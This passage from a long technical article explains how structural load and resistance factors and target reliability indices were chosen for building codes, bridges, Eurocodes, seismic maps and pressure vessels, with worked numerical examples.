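| 2 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
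| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Concrete and masonry structures are heavy, so their statistical weights are concentrated at low load ratios. The bureau's team acknowledged that these weights were its best estimates and were not based on extensive data. For wind and earthquakes, it treated ratios of 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 to the dead load as equally likely. The best factors were considerably more sensitive to the range of ratios included than to how the weights were distributed within that range.

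The squared difference penalises excess strength and missing strength equally, although a shortfall raises the failure probability by more than an equal excess lowers it. For a steel beam with a live load 1.5 times its dead load, a strength 5 percent below the requirement raises the notional failure probability from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 330, while a strength 5 percent above it lowers the probability to about 1 in 1,700. If half of the beams were 5 percent too weak and half 5 percent too strong, their average failure probability would be about a third higher than the target.

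The team preferred a simple function for its first attempt, though it knew that it could penalise weak designs more heavily, or minimise a building's total lifetime cost, which would require a discount rate.

### Where judgment overrode the optimum

The first constraint was on the dead load factor, which the calculations put at about 1.10. The formula for γ gives a similarly low value for a steel beam with equal dead and live loads. Dead load there has a sensitivity factor of only about 0.2, so its load factor is 1.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.10) = 1.11. Nearly half of this 11% allowance corrects for designers' tendency to underestimate weight. The team knew of no existing or proposed standard with a factor this low and doubted that the profession would accept it, so it fixed the factor at 1.2 and optimised the rest.

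This produced a different pair of factors for each material and load. To keep the code simple, the team then imposed a single factor on live load and snow. With either 1.6 or 1.7, φ for bending in steel and concrete came out close to the desired range of 0.80 to 0.85. The team chose 1.6 because it left the material committees slightly more room to adjust φ.

| Member and load | Best φ | Best factor on live load or snow | φ once that factor is 1.6 |
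|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam, live load | 0.96 | 2.10 | 0.78 |
| Steel beam, snow | 1.05 | 2.32 | 0.79 |
| Concrete beam, live load | 0.87 | 1.83 | 0.81 |
| Concrete beam, snow | 0.93 | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| Brick wall with target β of 7.5, live load | 0.38 | 4.10 | 0.22 |

(The concrete beams have Grade 60 reinforcement, the stronger of the two grades the team studied.)

For steel beams, the adopted factors look quite different from the optimum. But the required strength depends only on the load factors divided by φ. With the optimal pair, the requirement is 1.2/0.96 = 1.25 times the dead load plus 2.10/0.96 = 2.19 times the live load. With the adopted pair, it is 1.54 times the dead load plus 2.05 times the live load. The difference is small for most steel beams:

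| Live load / dead load | Strength required by the optimum, with dead load = 1 | Strength required by the adopted factors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.34 | 2.56 | +9% |
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.59 | +4% |
| 1.5 | 4.53 | 4.62 | +2% |
| 2 | 5.63 | 5.64 | +0.3% |
| 3 | 7.81 | 7.69 | −2% |
| 5 | 12.19 | 11.79 | −3% |

For steel, ratios from 1 to 2 have 80 percent of the weight, and at those ratios the adopted factors require between 0.3 and 4 percent more strength, so the constraints increase the required strength only slightly. An individual factor therefore means little by itself, since quite different sets of factors can produce nearly the same beam.

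### Wind, earthquakes and the final list

Wind and earthquakes needed more adjustment. For a steel beam under dead load, wind and ordinary live load, the unconstrained optimum was a φ of 1.11 with factors of 1.71 on wind and 0.61 on live load. A φ above 1 would treat the beam as stronger than its nominal strength. The team also wanted φ for bending to stay the same whatever load caused it, so it lowered the wind factor to 1.3 and set the live-load factor at 0.5. The strength needed for wind barely changed, because the ratio of the wind factor to φ was about 1.5 both before (1.71/1.11) and after (1.3/0.85).

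For earthquakes, the team combined data for Boston and Los Angeles because optimising for each city separately gave different factors. The combined optimum for steel was a load factor of 2.31 with a φ of 1.25, and the team reduced the load factor to 1.5. It also considered 1.3, to match wind, but with the same φ as for other loads, this would have put β below the target of 1.75.

The team set two of the smaller factors out of caution alone. When live load was combined with earthquakes, a live-load factor of 0.2 would have fitted the desired φ, but the factored load would often have been less than the average live load, so the team raised the factor to 0.5. The analysis of snow with earthquakes gave a snow factor close to zero, but the team thought it sensible to use 0.2 in places that have both hazards.

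A designer using the final list takes whichever of these combinations is most severe, where D, L, S, W and E are the nominal effects of dead load, live load, snow, wind and earthquake:

- 1.4D
- 1.2D + 1.6L
- 1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W)
- 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L
- 1.2D + 1.5E + (0.5L or 0.2S)
- 0.9D − (1.3W or 1.5E)

The first line sets a minimum for structures with almost no live load. The last line is for loads that counteract each other, as in the masonry example with a safety factor of 2. The factors in the last line correspond to a β of only 2.0 for wind. Reaching 2.5, the target when wind and dead load act together, would have required a wind factor of 1.5.

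The 6-metre beam from the first section shows how the list works. Its dead load moment is 18 kilonewton-metres and its live load moment is 27, so the factored load effect is 1.2 × 18 + 1.6 × 27 = 64.8 kilonewton-metres. With φ = 0.85, the factored resistance is 0.85 × 75 = 63.75, and the beam narrowly fails the check. With φ = 0.90, the factored resistance is 67.5 and it passes.

The steel committee was responsible for choosing between those two values. To help such committees, the team drew charts relating φ to β. For a typical steel beam with a basic live load equal to its dead load, φ = 0.80 gives a β of 3.1, φ = 0.85 gives 2.8, and φ = 0.90 gives 2.5. Each increase of 0.05 in φ therefore multiplies the notional failure probability by about two and a half. A committee could also ask for more reliability where failure gives little warning. In the team's examples, a β of 3.5 for shear in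 concrete beams without stirrups required a φ of about 0.5.

The new factors made β more uniform. For steel beams under various loads, a representative set of existing designs had values from 2.1 to 3.1, and a set designed with the new factors and φ = 0.85 had values from 2.5 to 3.0. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because only the first set included a beam under dead load and wind with no live load. The amount of steel changed modestly. A typical roof beam needed 4 percent more strength than before and a typical floor beam 4 percent less, though one beam loaded mainly by wind needed 18 percent more.

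### From the report to the building codes

The factors had no legal force when they were published. The A58 committee, which included researchers, officials and industry representatives, had to reach consensus on them after a public comment period. It adopted them in the 1982 edition of its standard, which the American Society of Civil Engineers took over as Standard 7 in 1985.

In 1986, the American Institute of Steel Construction published an LRFD specification that used the load factors. Engineered timber followed in 1995, and the American Concrete Institute included them in an appendix to its 1996 code. By 2000 they were also in the International Building Code, the new model code for the United States. According to NIST's retrospective, the load factors changed only slightly over those two decades. Ellingwood, writing in the retrospective, attributes their acceptance partly to the bureau's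 position, since engineers saw the bureau as representing the whole profession and not one building material.

### A separate calibration for bridges

The building factors did not cover bridges because Special Publication 577 had excluded vehicle loads. Ontario published a bridge code based on limit states in 1979. American work began in August 1986 with a project to draft a comprehensive specification for the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), whose bridge specifications the states use (Kulicki, 2011, *The U.S. Experience with Developing and Implementing a Probability Based Limit States*).

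*Structural reliability as applied to highway bridges* (Nowak and Szerszen, 2000) describes the calibration. The researchers chose about 200 bridges from different regions, favouring types that engineers were likely to keep building. They calculated the load effects and strength of each bridge's main parts, built statistical models of both, and computed β for bridges designed to the existing specifications. They then set a target β of 3.5 and looked for factors that would bring new designs close to it.

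The traffic data came from a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario because, according to *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007), the available American truck measurements were inadequate or flawed. The surveyors had tried to pick out heavy trucks, and the researchers treated the sample as two weeks of traffic on a road with 1,000 trucks a day. They calculated each truck's effect on spans of 10 to 200 feet and extrapolated from those two weeks to the heaviest load in 75 years, a period about 2,000 times as long. They also had to guess how often heavy trucks crossed side by side, and assumed that about one in 15 had another heavy truck beside it.

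The project's terms also required assuming that maintenance would preserve each bridge's original strength and that trucks would not become heavier. An old bridge that has weakened or carries heavier trucks would be less reliable than the calculation implies.

The researchers improved uniformity partly by changing the nominal load. The old specifications used either a standard three-axle truck or a uniform load with one concentrated force. The average heaviest load in 75 years was between 1.6 and 2.1 times this nominal load, depending on the span, so any single load factor would have suited some spans much better than others. The new specifications apply the truck and a uniform load of 9.3 kilonewtons per metre together. This keeps the ratio between 1.25 and 1.35, so one factor can serve all of these spans.

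Nowak and Szerszen also chose the factors in a different order from the bureau's team. They first set each load factor so that the factored load had a chosen probability of being exceeded, and then fitted the resistance factors to the target β. For example, the weight of concrete poured on site averages 1.05 times its nominal value, with a coefficient of variation of 0.10, so the code's dead-load factor of 1.25 is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Asphalt surfacing averages its nominal weight, with a coefficient of variation of 0.25, so its factor of 1.5 is 2 standard deviations above the mean. If the weights are normally distributed, each has a 2 or 3 percent chance of exceeding its factored value.

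Finally, the researchers rounded the factors to the nearest 0.05. Nowak and Szerszen acknowledge that code writers often decide arbitrarily to use only a few different factors.

This calibration is hard to retrace from the published record. Nowak wrote the main report in 1991, though it is dated 1999. In 1993 AASHTO approved the fourth draft of its code, with factors chosen after he had finished. The report therefore analyses bridges designed to the 1989 specifications and does not match the code it is meant to explain. AASHTO later asked for an updated account, including the number of measurements behind each statistic, but Kulicki and colleagues replied that this information was not available. They could trace some of the dead-load statistics to Special Publication 577 and others to the Ontario Ministry of Transportation, but no report existed to support the Ministry's statistics. Nowak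 and Iatsko (2017) have since recalculated the factors in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, noting that the original statistics dated from the 1970s and early 1980s.

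## How the target probabilities were chosen

Load and resistance factors can be calculated as easily for a target reliability index (β) of 2 as for one of 4, so committees need other grounds for choosing the target. They have chosen targets in three ways: by measuring the reliability of designs that people already accept, by minimising the combined cost of construction and failure, and by limiting the risk to life.

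### Inferring a target from accepted practice

The National Bureau of Standards based its 1980 targets on existing practice, in which reliability indices varied widely. The lowest index its team calculated was 1.5, for some metal members in tension, and the highest was over 7, for masonry walls under almost central loads. Many beams and columns had values between 2.5 and 3.0 under dead load combined with live load, snow or wind. These combinations govern many designs in the United States, and engineers generally agreed that the designs were satisfactory, so the team set its targets in this range, at 3.0 for live load or snow and 2.5 for wind. Its earthquake target of 1.75 is midway between its values for steel beams in Boston (2.0) and Los Angeles (1.5).

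Taken literally, these targets mean a member is about 30 times as likely to reach its limit state under earthquake load as under live load. The wind and earthquake values were low partly because an old rule raised allowable stresses by a third when those loads acted. The reason for the rule was that all the loads were unlikely to peak together.

The team suspected that the real gap was smaller. Cladding carries some of the wind load, and a frame can shift load from a weak member to stronger ones, but the calculations left out both effects. Structures also did not seem to have problems with wind or earthquakes. The team did not estimate how much β these effects were worth, so it kept the lower values and gave the profession four options:

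- show by analysis or tests that the usual wind and earthquake calculations are conservative
- show that designs for dead, live and snow loads are safer than they need to be
- explain why a lower level of safety is appropriate for wind and earthquakes
- raise the wind and earthquake loads, or their factors, until reliability matches that for other loads

The team could see arguments for and against all four, and thought the whole profession should debate them.

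This method can be called circular, because the target comes from the same designs that the new factors then reproduce. New designs that meet the target are therefore about as safe as old ones, which doesn't show that either is safe enough. The team replied that its aim was more modest. It wanted designs that were "essentially the same, in an overall sense", because codes should change cautiously, and it wanted to remove inconsistencies between them. It also left each material committee free to choose its own β. The circularity is therefore a problem for anyone who cites a β of 3.0 as proof of safety, but not for the team's own claim.

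Copying existing practice also has a technical advantage, described in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020). Errors in the statistics tend to cancel because they affect both the target and the new designs. Suppose accepted designs have a mean strength of twice the mean load, and engineers believe the combined coefficient of variation is 0.20. The lognormal formula gives β = ln 2/0.20 = 3.5. If the true coefficient is 0.25, β is really 2.8, but a committee that copies existing practice gets a strength-to-load ratio of 2 with either coefficient. A committee that sets β at 3.5 without reference to existing practice would require a ratio of 2.0 with the first coefficient and 2.4 with the second.

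The errors cancel only if they affect all the designs in the same way. Köhler notes that design equations contain different amounts of "hidden safety", from conservative assumptions that engineers added over the years. The difference between a β of 7.4 for a brick wall and 2.0 for a concrete beam may therefore be partly due to the masonry formula being less realistic. Comparisons between wind and live load have the same weakness.

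The method also assumes that society has accepted the present level of risk. Köhler considers this a strong but reasonable assumption, because codes are not so strict that they prevent necessary construction and the public seems to tolerate the remaining danger. The evidence is weakest for earthquakes, where the target is lowest, because most buildings have never experienced their design earthquake and a lack of complaints is little evidence of how they would perform in one.

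### Minimising total cost

American engineers had already considered cost informally when setting targets. According to the National Bureau of Standards, an earlier proposal for steel buildings gave connections a target failure probability about 300 times lower than that of beams and columns. Connections cost little compared with the damage their failure can cause, so making them stronger is worth the expense, but the size of the reduction was arbitrary.

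A cost optimisation would calculate it. Extra strength costs money during construction and saves money if it prevents a failure. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, writes the total cost as

C = C₀ + C₁X + nC_f P

Here X is the amount of strength, C₁ is the cost of each unit of it, and C₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on strength. P is the annual probability of failure, C_f is the cost of a failure, and n is the number of years. If P falls exponentially with strength, as P = e^(−X/a), the total cost is lowest when

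P = aC₁/(nC_f)

The product aC₁ is the price of enough strength to divide the failure probability by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a hypothetical building costs $5 million, and its failure would cost $20 million, including rebuilding, lost business and compensation. Adding enough strength to cut the failure probability tenfold costs $100,000, so aC₁ is 100,000/ln 10, or about $43,400. Over 50 years, the best annual failure probability is 43,400/(50 × 20,000,000), or about 1 in 23,000, which corresponds to a β of 3.9. The costs of strength in the table are measured from a design with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

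| Annual failure probability | Cost of extra strength | Expected failure cost over 50 years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 23,000 | $136,200 | $43,400 | $179,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $210,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $300,000 | $1,000 | $301,000 |

For failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the total cost stays within about $30,000 of its minimum, or 0.6 percent of the building's price. Cost alone therefore narrows the target only to within about a factor of ten. A failure probability ten times the optimum adds about $290,000 to the total, while one ten times lower adds about $60,000, so a committee that is unsure of its numbers should prefer a higher β.

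Köhler uses a fuller version that discounts future losses and allows for buildings becoming obsolete. In effect, it replaces n with 1/(i + ω), where i is the annual interest rate and ω is the annual rate of obsolescence. With i at 3 percent and ω at 2 percent, n falls from 50 years to 20, and the best β for the example drops from 3.9 to 3.7. Köhler puts society's interest rate between about 2 and 5 percent, and over that range the example's best β falls only from 3.8 to 3.6. Private owners typically use a higher rate, so they would choose less safety.

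His analysis also shows why an optimisation can leave out gross errors, which are mistakes in design, construction or use that lie outside the modelled variation. Suppose such mistakes add 1 in 10,000 to the annual failure probability of every design in the table. Every sum then rises by $100,000, and the same design is still the cheapest. This holds only if extra strength has little effect on whether a mistake makes the building collapse. If a stronger frame survives more mistakes, the optimum moves towards more strength.

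The most widely used results of this kind are in *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists. The table shows the chapter's recommended values of β for one year. A β of 3.1 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, and 4.7 to about 1 in a million.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
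|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The consequence class depends on the ratio of total cost (construction plus the direct cost of failure) to construction cost. Ratios below about 2 are minor and cover structures such as silos and masts. Ratios of 2 to 5 are moderate and cover offices and apartment buildings, and ratios of 5 to 10 cover hospitals, theatres and main bridges. Above 10, if the losses are also large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built. The invented building has a ratio of 4, and its optimum of 3.7 to 3.9 lies between the values of 3.3 and 4.2 for moderate consequences, so in this scheme its safety is rather expensive.

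JCSS requires a higher β for a part that would break suddenly than for one that gives warning, and allows a lower β for a structure that will stand for less than ten years. For lasting damage that endangers nobody, the annual β targets are only 1.3 to 2.3.

JCSS also recommends a lower target when the coefficient of variation of the load or the strength is above 40 percent, as it often is for earthquakes, because high reliability then becomes prohibitively expensive. Under the lognormal formula, raising β by 1 takes 18 percent more strength for the 6-metre beam and, with the bureau's 1980 statistics, about 46 percent more for a steel beam that carries only wind. This added expense is a reason to accept less safety against wind and earthquakes, which the bureau's team had asked the profession to find, but it does not determine the values of 2.5 and 1.75.

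In *Target Reliability II*, slides for a 2025 JCSS course, Köhler explains that the optimisation behind the JCSS table represents a whole class of structures by one strength and one load, with variabilities typical of the class. Köhler gives the same nine values and concedes that it is difficult to decide which class a structure belongs to. The table defines the relative cost of safety only loosely. Code committees usually assume moderate consequences and a medium cost, then adopt 4.2 without doing their own optimisation.

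The cost of failure is also hard to estimate. Köhler suggests assuming that existing codes are optimal on average and working out what cost of failure would make them so. But a target calculated from that cost partly restates existing practice, so it is again open to the charge of circularity.

Köhler would prefer to drop the target and choose the load and resistance factors that minimise the expected cost of all the structures a code covers. This would account for differences between structures that a single β does not reflect, but it would still require a cost of failure for each type of structure.

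### Limits on the risk to life

A design optimised only for money can allow deaths that society would pay to prevent. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, point out that the JCSS targets therefore don't guarantee an acceptable level of life safety. They add a minimum reliability based on the marginal life-saving cost principle, which requires society to keep investing in safety as long as saving one more life costs less than society is willing to pay.

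Engineers often derive that amount from the life quality index. In its basic form, the index is

L = g^q ℓ

where g is income per person, ℓ is life expectancy, and q depends on how people divide their time between work and leisure. A safety measure is worthwhile if it increases L. If it takes a small fraction s of income, it must therefore raise life expectancy by a fraction of more than qs.

Köhler lists the resulting amounts for several countries, in 2008 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. At an interest rate of 3 percent, society should pay up to $2.8 million to save one more life in the United States, $3.5 million in Norway, $712,000 in Brazil and $48,000 in Mali. Köhler stresses that these sums are what an economy can afford to spend on reducing a small risk, not the value of a person's life.

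With the exponential formula for failure probability, the highest acceptable annual probability is

P = aC₁(i + ω)/(W N)

where W is the amount society will pay to save a life and N is the expected number of deaths in a failure. If the $5 million building were in the United States and its failure would kill ten people, the limit would be 43,400 × 0.05/(2.83 million × 10), or about 1 in 13,000. The cost optimum with the same interest rate was 1 in 9,200, so the building would need to be stronger than the optimum.

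The two formulas differ only in that W N replaces the cost of failure, so the limit on risk to life governs when the value placed on the expected deaths exceeds the total failure cost used in the optimisation. In the example, this happens at eight deaths. The principle adds the least protection where incomes are lowest. In Mali, with the same construction costs, the limit for ten deaths would be a failure probability of about 1 in 220, so the cost optimum would govern.

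In 2015, ISO 2394, the international standard for structural reliability, combined the JCSS targets with minimum values of this kind. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* follows the same logic and uses the higher of the cost-optimal β and the minimum β for life safety.

Even the higher of the two may fall below what engineers now provide. *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* (2025) warns that the life quality index can allow more risk to life than current design does. This is partly because the acceptable probability in the formula rises in proportion to the cost of strength, with no upper limit, so the occupants of a building that is expensive to strengthen can face a high risk. The problem matters most for members whose failure could kill many people. For these, the paper infers annual targets from the risk people already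 accept under the Eurocodes.

Some countries set an upper limit on the risk to any one person. In Vrouwenvelder's version, the annual probability of failure times the probability that a failure kills a given person must stay below 1 in 100,000 times a factor that depends on the cost of safety and on how voluntary the risk is. If the factor is 1 and a collapse would kill a given occupant one time in ten, the building's annual failure probability must be below 1 in 10,000.

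For comparison, Vrouwenvelder puts the annual risk of death at about 1 in 13,000 for travel by car and 1 in 9,000 for accidents at home. Such comparisons help a committee choose the factor, but the probability of death in a collapse is hard to assess. Vrouwenvelder notes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that limits on individual risk can be stricter than the usual targets, which focus on the total number of deaths.

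### The Eurocode targets

EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis for structural design, divides structures into three consequence classes. The table compares the EN 1990 values with the JCSS values for the corresponding consequences at a normal cost of safety.

| Consequences | Eurocode β, 50 years | Probability of failure in 50 years | Eurocode β, 1 year | JCSS β, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
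| Low | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Medium | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| High | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The Eurocode's annual failure probability is a tenth of the JCSS value for medium consequences and about a fiftieth for high consequences. The Eurocode's annual values are roughly 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, so they look more like round numbers than the results of a calculation.

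Köhler found no document showing how the annual value of 4.7 was derived. He considers it high compared with values from cost optimisation and life safety, with earlier national codes, and with the reliability that the Eurocode's own factors provide. The value is older than the code. Vrouwenvelder's list of values published around 1985 includes the same pair, 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years, from a 1981 German study by König and Hosser.

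Vrouwenvelder separates the central value of a target from the differences between classes. Code writers took the central value from earlier codes and adjusted it for economic losses, risk to life and harm to the environment. EN 1990 likewise names long building experience as the main basis for its factors. However, one of its annexes calls the listed values minimums that every design should meet, while another calls them targets that designs need to meet only on average.

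The code moves designs between classes by multiplying harmful loads by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. Köhler found that this changed β by less than the difference between the class targets. Changing the mix of permanent and variable load shifted β by about as much as the difference between the lowest and highest classes, so a structure in a higher class could be less reliable than one in a lower class.

National targets have varied even more widely. Vrouwenvelder reproduces a 2000 survey by the International Association for Bridge and Structural Engineering, in which annual reliability indices from 12 countries lie between about 3.1 and 5.0, a range over which the notional failure probability changes by a factor of more than 3,000. This does not mean that buildings in one country fail thousands of times as often as those in another, because some of the spread comes from countries setting different targets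 for different classes of structure, and some may come from different statistical assumptions. Countries that share the Eurocodes also choose some of the parameters themselves. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has studied how those choices affect the reliability of beams, columns and other members.

A second generation of Eurocodes was due by 2026. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tested the final draft of EN 1990 on 810 design situations. Each country must choose one of three rules for combining loads. The simplest rule applies a factor of 1.35 to permanent load and 1.5 to variable load. Each of the other two uses the more severe result of two checks. One check reduces the permanent load by 15 percent, and the other reduces or ignores the variable load.

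The simplest rule gave an average 50-year β of 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, while the other two gave 3.51 and 3.48. But it was also the least consistent, with β ranging from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000. Köhler and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24 by using separate factors of 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for the weight of people and furniture, and by lowering the factor on permanent load to 1.19.

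Köhler and colleagues advise caution about the averages, which depend on the statistics they used. Different assumptions can put the averages above 3.8, though still with a wide scatter. Countries have used all three rules for about 20 years, and Köhler and colleagues knew of no evidence that any of them had led to more failures. This supports the view that the lower averages are tolerable, but it also means that some countries' designs have fallen short of 3.8 without visible harm.

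### Lower targets for existing structures

Making a beam thicker adds little cost during design. Strengthening the same beam in an occupied building can mean closing floors, removing finishes and propping up the structure. This higher cost raises the optimal failure probability. If strengthening the $5 million building cost ten times as much as adding the strength during design, the optimal annual failure probability would rise tenfold, from 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 920, and β would fall from 3.7 to 3.1.

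JCSS recommends a lower reliability target for existing structures because making them safer costs more. For moderate consequences, its target annual reliability index (β) falls from 4.2 when the cost of safety is normal to 3.3 when it is large.

Steenbergen and colleagues derive annual targets for new and deteriorating structures from the same economic model, using the marginal cost of reliability, the consequences of failure and the uncertainty in loads and strengths. In *A practical framework for determining target reliability indices*, Su, Zhang and colleagues justify separate targets on the practical ground that owners of ageing structures have limited money for maintenance and strengthening.

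The cost argument explains why an old bridge may have a higher risk of failure than a new one, but the people who cross it are no less vulnerable. A limit on individual risk therefore matters more for old bridges, because it can stop the target reliability from falling as far as it would if it were based on repair costs alone.

### A 1 percent chance of collapse

The bureau's β of 1.75 for earthquakes applies to individual members, but a building may survive the loss of one beam or collapse because a single column fails. American seismic design now sets a target for the whole building, and engineers meet it by adjusting the ground motion they design for.

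Earlier American maps showed the ground motion that earthquakes had a 2 percent chance of exceeding in 50 years. *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States* (2007) explains that designing for this motion would give every building the same chance of collapse if each one could resist the mapped motion and no more. But the motion that makes a building collapse is uncertain, and places differ in how often they have shaking well beyond the mapped value.

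As an invented example, suppose a building has a 10 percent chance of collapse if the strongest shaking in 50 years is between one and two times the mapped motion, and a 50 percent chance if it is stronger. Two towns both have a 2 percent chance of exceeding the mapped motion, but the chance of shaking more than twice as strong is 0.2 percent in the first town and 1 percent in the second. Ignoring weaker shaking, the chance of collapse is 0.018 × 0.1 + 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.28 percent in the first town and 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6 percent in the second. Buildings that satisfy the same rule are therefore about twice as likely to collapse in the second town.

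The newer maps, which the American load standard adopted in its 2010 edition, correct for this. For each location, the mapmakers start with a trial design motion and a fragility curve, which gives the probability of collapse at each strength of shaking. They combine the curve with the local probabilities of shaking to find the chance of collapse in 50 years, then adjust the design motion and repeat this until the chance is 1 percent.

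NEHRP, the US government's earthquake programme, says that in most locations, buildings designed with the new maps have about a 1 percent chance of collapsing during an assumed 50-year life. It traces the idea to a standard published in 2005. According to *Significant changes from ASCE 7-05 to ASCE 7-10, part 1*, the change reduced design motions by as much as 30 percent in some places.

A probability of 1 percent over 50 years corresponds to a β of 2.3. That is about 1 in 5,000 per year, or an annual β of 3.5, which falls between the JCSS values for moderate consequences when the cost of safety is large and when it is normal. The 1 percent figure can't be compared directly with the bureau's β of 1.75, because the bureau's value applies to a member reaching its limit state, which can happen without the building collapsing.

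The maps do not reach the target everywhere. Near known active faults, they cap the design motion at a value calculated for a characteristic earthquake on the fault. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) reports that these caps leave some places, mainly in coastal California, with a risk above the target. The maps also use one generic fragility curve. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) reports that the design motions may be too low where the tectonic setting differs greatly from the one used to develop that curve.

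## Safety margins in machines, pressure vessels and aircraft

Mechanical engineers had the same probability theory as structural engineers but adopted it unevenly. An airliner's wing must still carry 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, a ratio that dates from the 1930s and has no stated failure probability. The airliner's flight controls, however, must meet a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failure.

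### Stress-strength interference

Mechanical engineers call Freudenthal's calculation stress-strength interference, because failures come from the range where the distributions of stress and strength overlap.

Suppose the largest stress in a machine part each year averages 320 megapascals (MPa), with a standard deviation of 30 MPa, and the part's strength averages 500 MPa, with a standard deviation of 40 MPa. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the reliability index β is 3.6 and the part has about a 1 in 6,300 chance of failing in a year. This probability is much smaller than the overlap between the two distributions. Their curves cross near 399 MPa, and the overlapping tails have a combined area of about 1 percent, roughly 60 times the failure probability, because a failure usually requires both a high stress and a weak part in the same machine.

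Dearborn (1970), in *Probabilistic Structure Design*, credits an engineer named Haugen with general procedures of this kind for aerospace parts, based on normal distributions. Steel mills already collected some of the data these procedures need. Quality-control staff at steel companies told Dearborn that test specimens were usually well above the specified minimum strength. They regarded the excess as a bonus for the customer, but designers couldn't use it because the mills guaranteed only the minimum. The mills tested about ten specimens from each batch, which Dearborn thought was enough for a reasonable statistical estimate when combined with past results.

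Fatigue complicates the calculation. Repeated loading starts cracks and makes them grow, so a part's strength falls as it is used. If the average strength of the part above drops while everything else stays the same, its annual failure probability rises quickly:

| Average strength (MPa) | β for one year | Annual failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.6 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 470 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
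| 440 | 2.4 | 1 in 120 |

An engineer can keep the annual probability of failure below 1 in 740 by making the part stronger, replacing it before its average strength falls below 470 MPa, or inspecting it for cracks. If each inspection finds 90 percent of dangerous cracks, and cracks grow slowly enough for two inspections before the part breaks, the two together miss only 1 percent. This assumes that the inspections miss cracks independently, which is wrong for a crack hidden under a fitting. The calculated failure probability of a part that wears out therefore depends on its age and on maintenance that the designer doesn't control.

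### Pressure vessels

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the main American code for boilers and pressure vessels. One of the code's limits on stress is the steel's tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks) divided by a fixed factor. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reprints a history of these limits by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder. The last column of the table applies the factors to a steel with a tensile strength of 70,000 pounds per square inch (psi).

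| Period | Factor on tensile strength | Allowable stress (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 5 | 14,000 |
| From the war until 1998 | About 4 | 17,500 |
| From 1998 | About 3.5 | 20,000 |

A vessel designed to the last limit can have walls about 30 percent thinner than one designed to the first. The reduction is smaller for many steels because the code also limits stress to two-thirds of the yield strength. If this steel yields at 28,000 psi, the yield-based limit is about 18,700 psi, so the 1998 change raises the allowable stress by 7 percent instead of 14.

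The first reduction was meant to save steel during the war. The second was a response to foreign competition. Most other countries didn't use tensile strength to set the limit, so their manufacturers could build lighter vessels. In 1996 the ASME committees asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a closely associated group, whether a lower factor would be safe. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) contains two reports that review burst tests, failure records, fatigue and fracture, improvements in materials and welding, and foreign codes. Bernstein and Yoder also cite better methods of analysis, quality control systems introduced in 1973, and a long record of satisfactory service.

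Their history gives no failure probability for any of the three factors. The committees knew that vessels built with a factor of 4 had performed well and that manufacturing had improved since, so they inferred that some of the margin was unnecessary. That is decent evidence for a small reduction, but it doesn't show how much margin is left. Oak Ridge used a similar comparison when it judged the 2021 edition of the code to be as safe as the 2007 edition. It checked whether the changed rules violated the older edition's safety assumptions.

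A fixed factor works better for pressure vessels than it might seem to, because other rules cut off the dangerous tails of the strength and load distributions. Manufacturers pressure-test vessels before use, and under one division of the code an inspector can reject a vessel that visibly distorts, which removes some of the weakest. Unlike wind loads, pressure can be capped with a relief valve. The boiler rules limit it during operation to 1.2 times the maximum allowable working pressure, which keeps the main stress in the wall below 80 percent of yield.

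These protections give little assurance about an old vessel with a corroded wall. ASME's construction rules stop applying once a vessel enters service, and other standards then cover its inspection. Oak Ridge reviewed three sets of federal pipeline regulations and found that only one incorporated a standard for inspecting vessels in service. None required a formal assessment of whether a damaged vessel was still fit to use.

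### The 1.5 factor for aircraft structures

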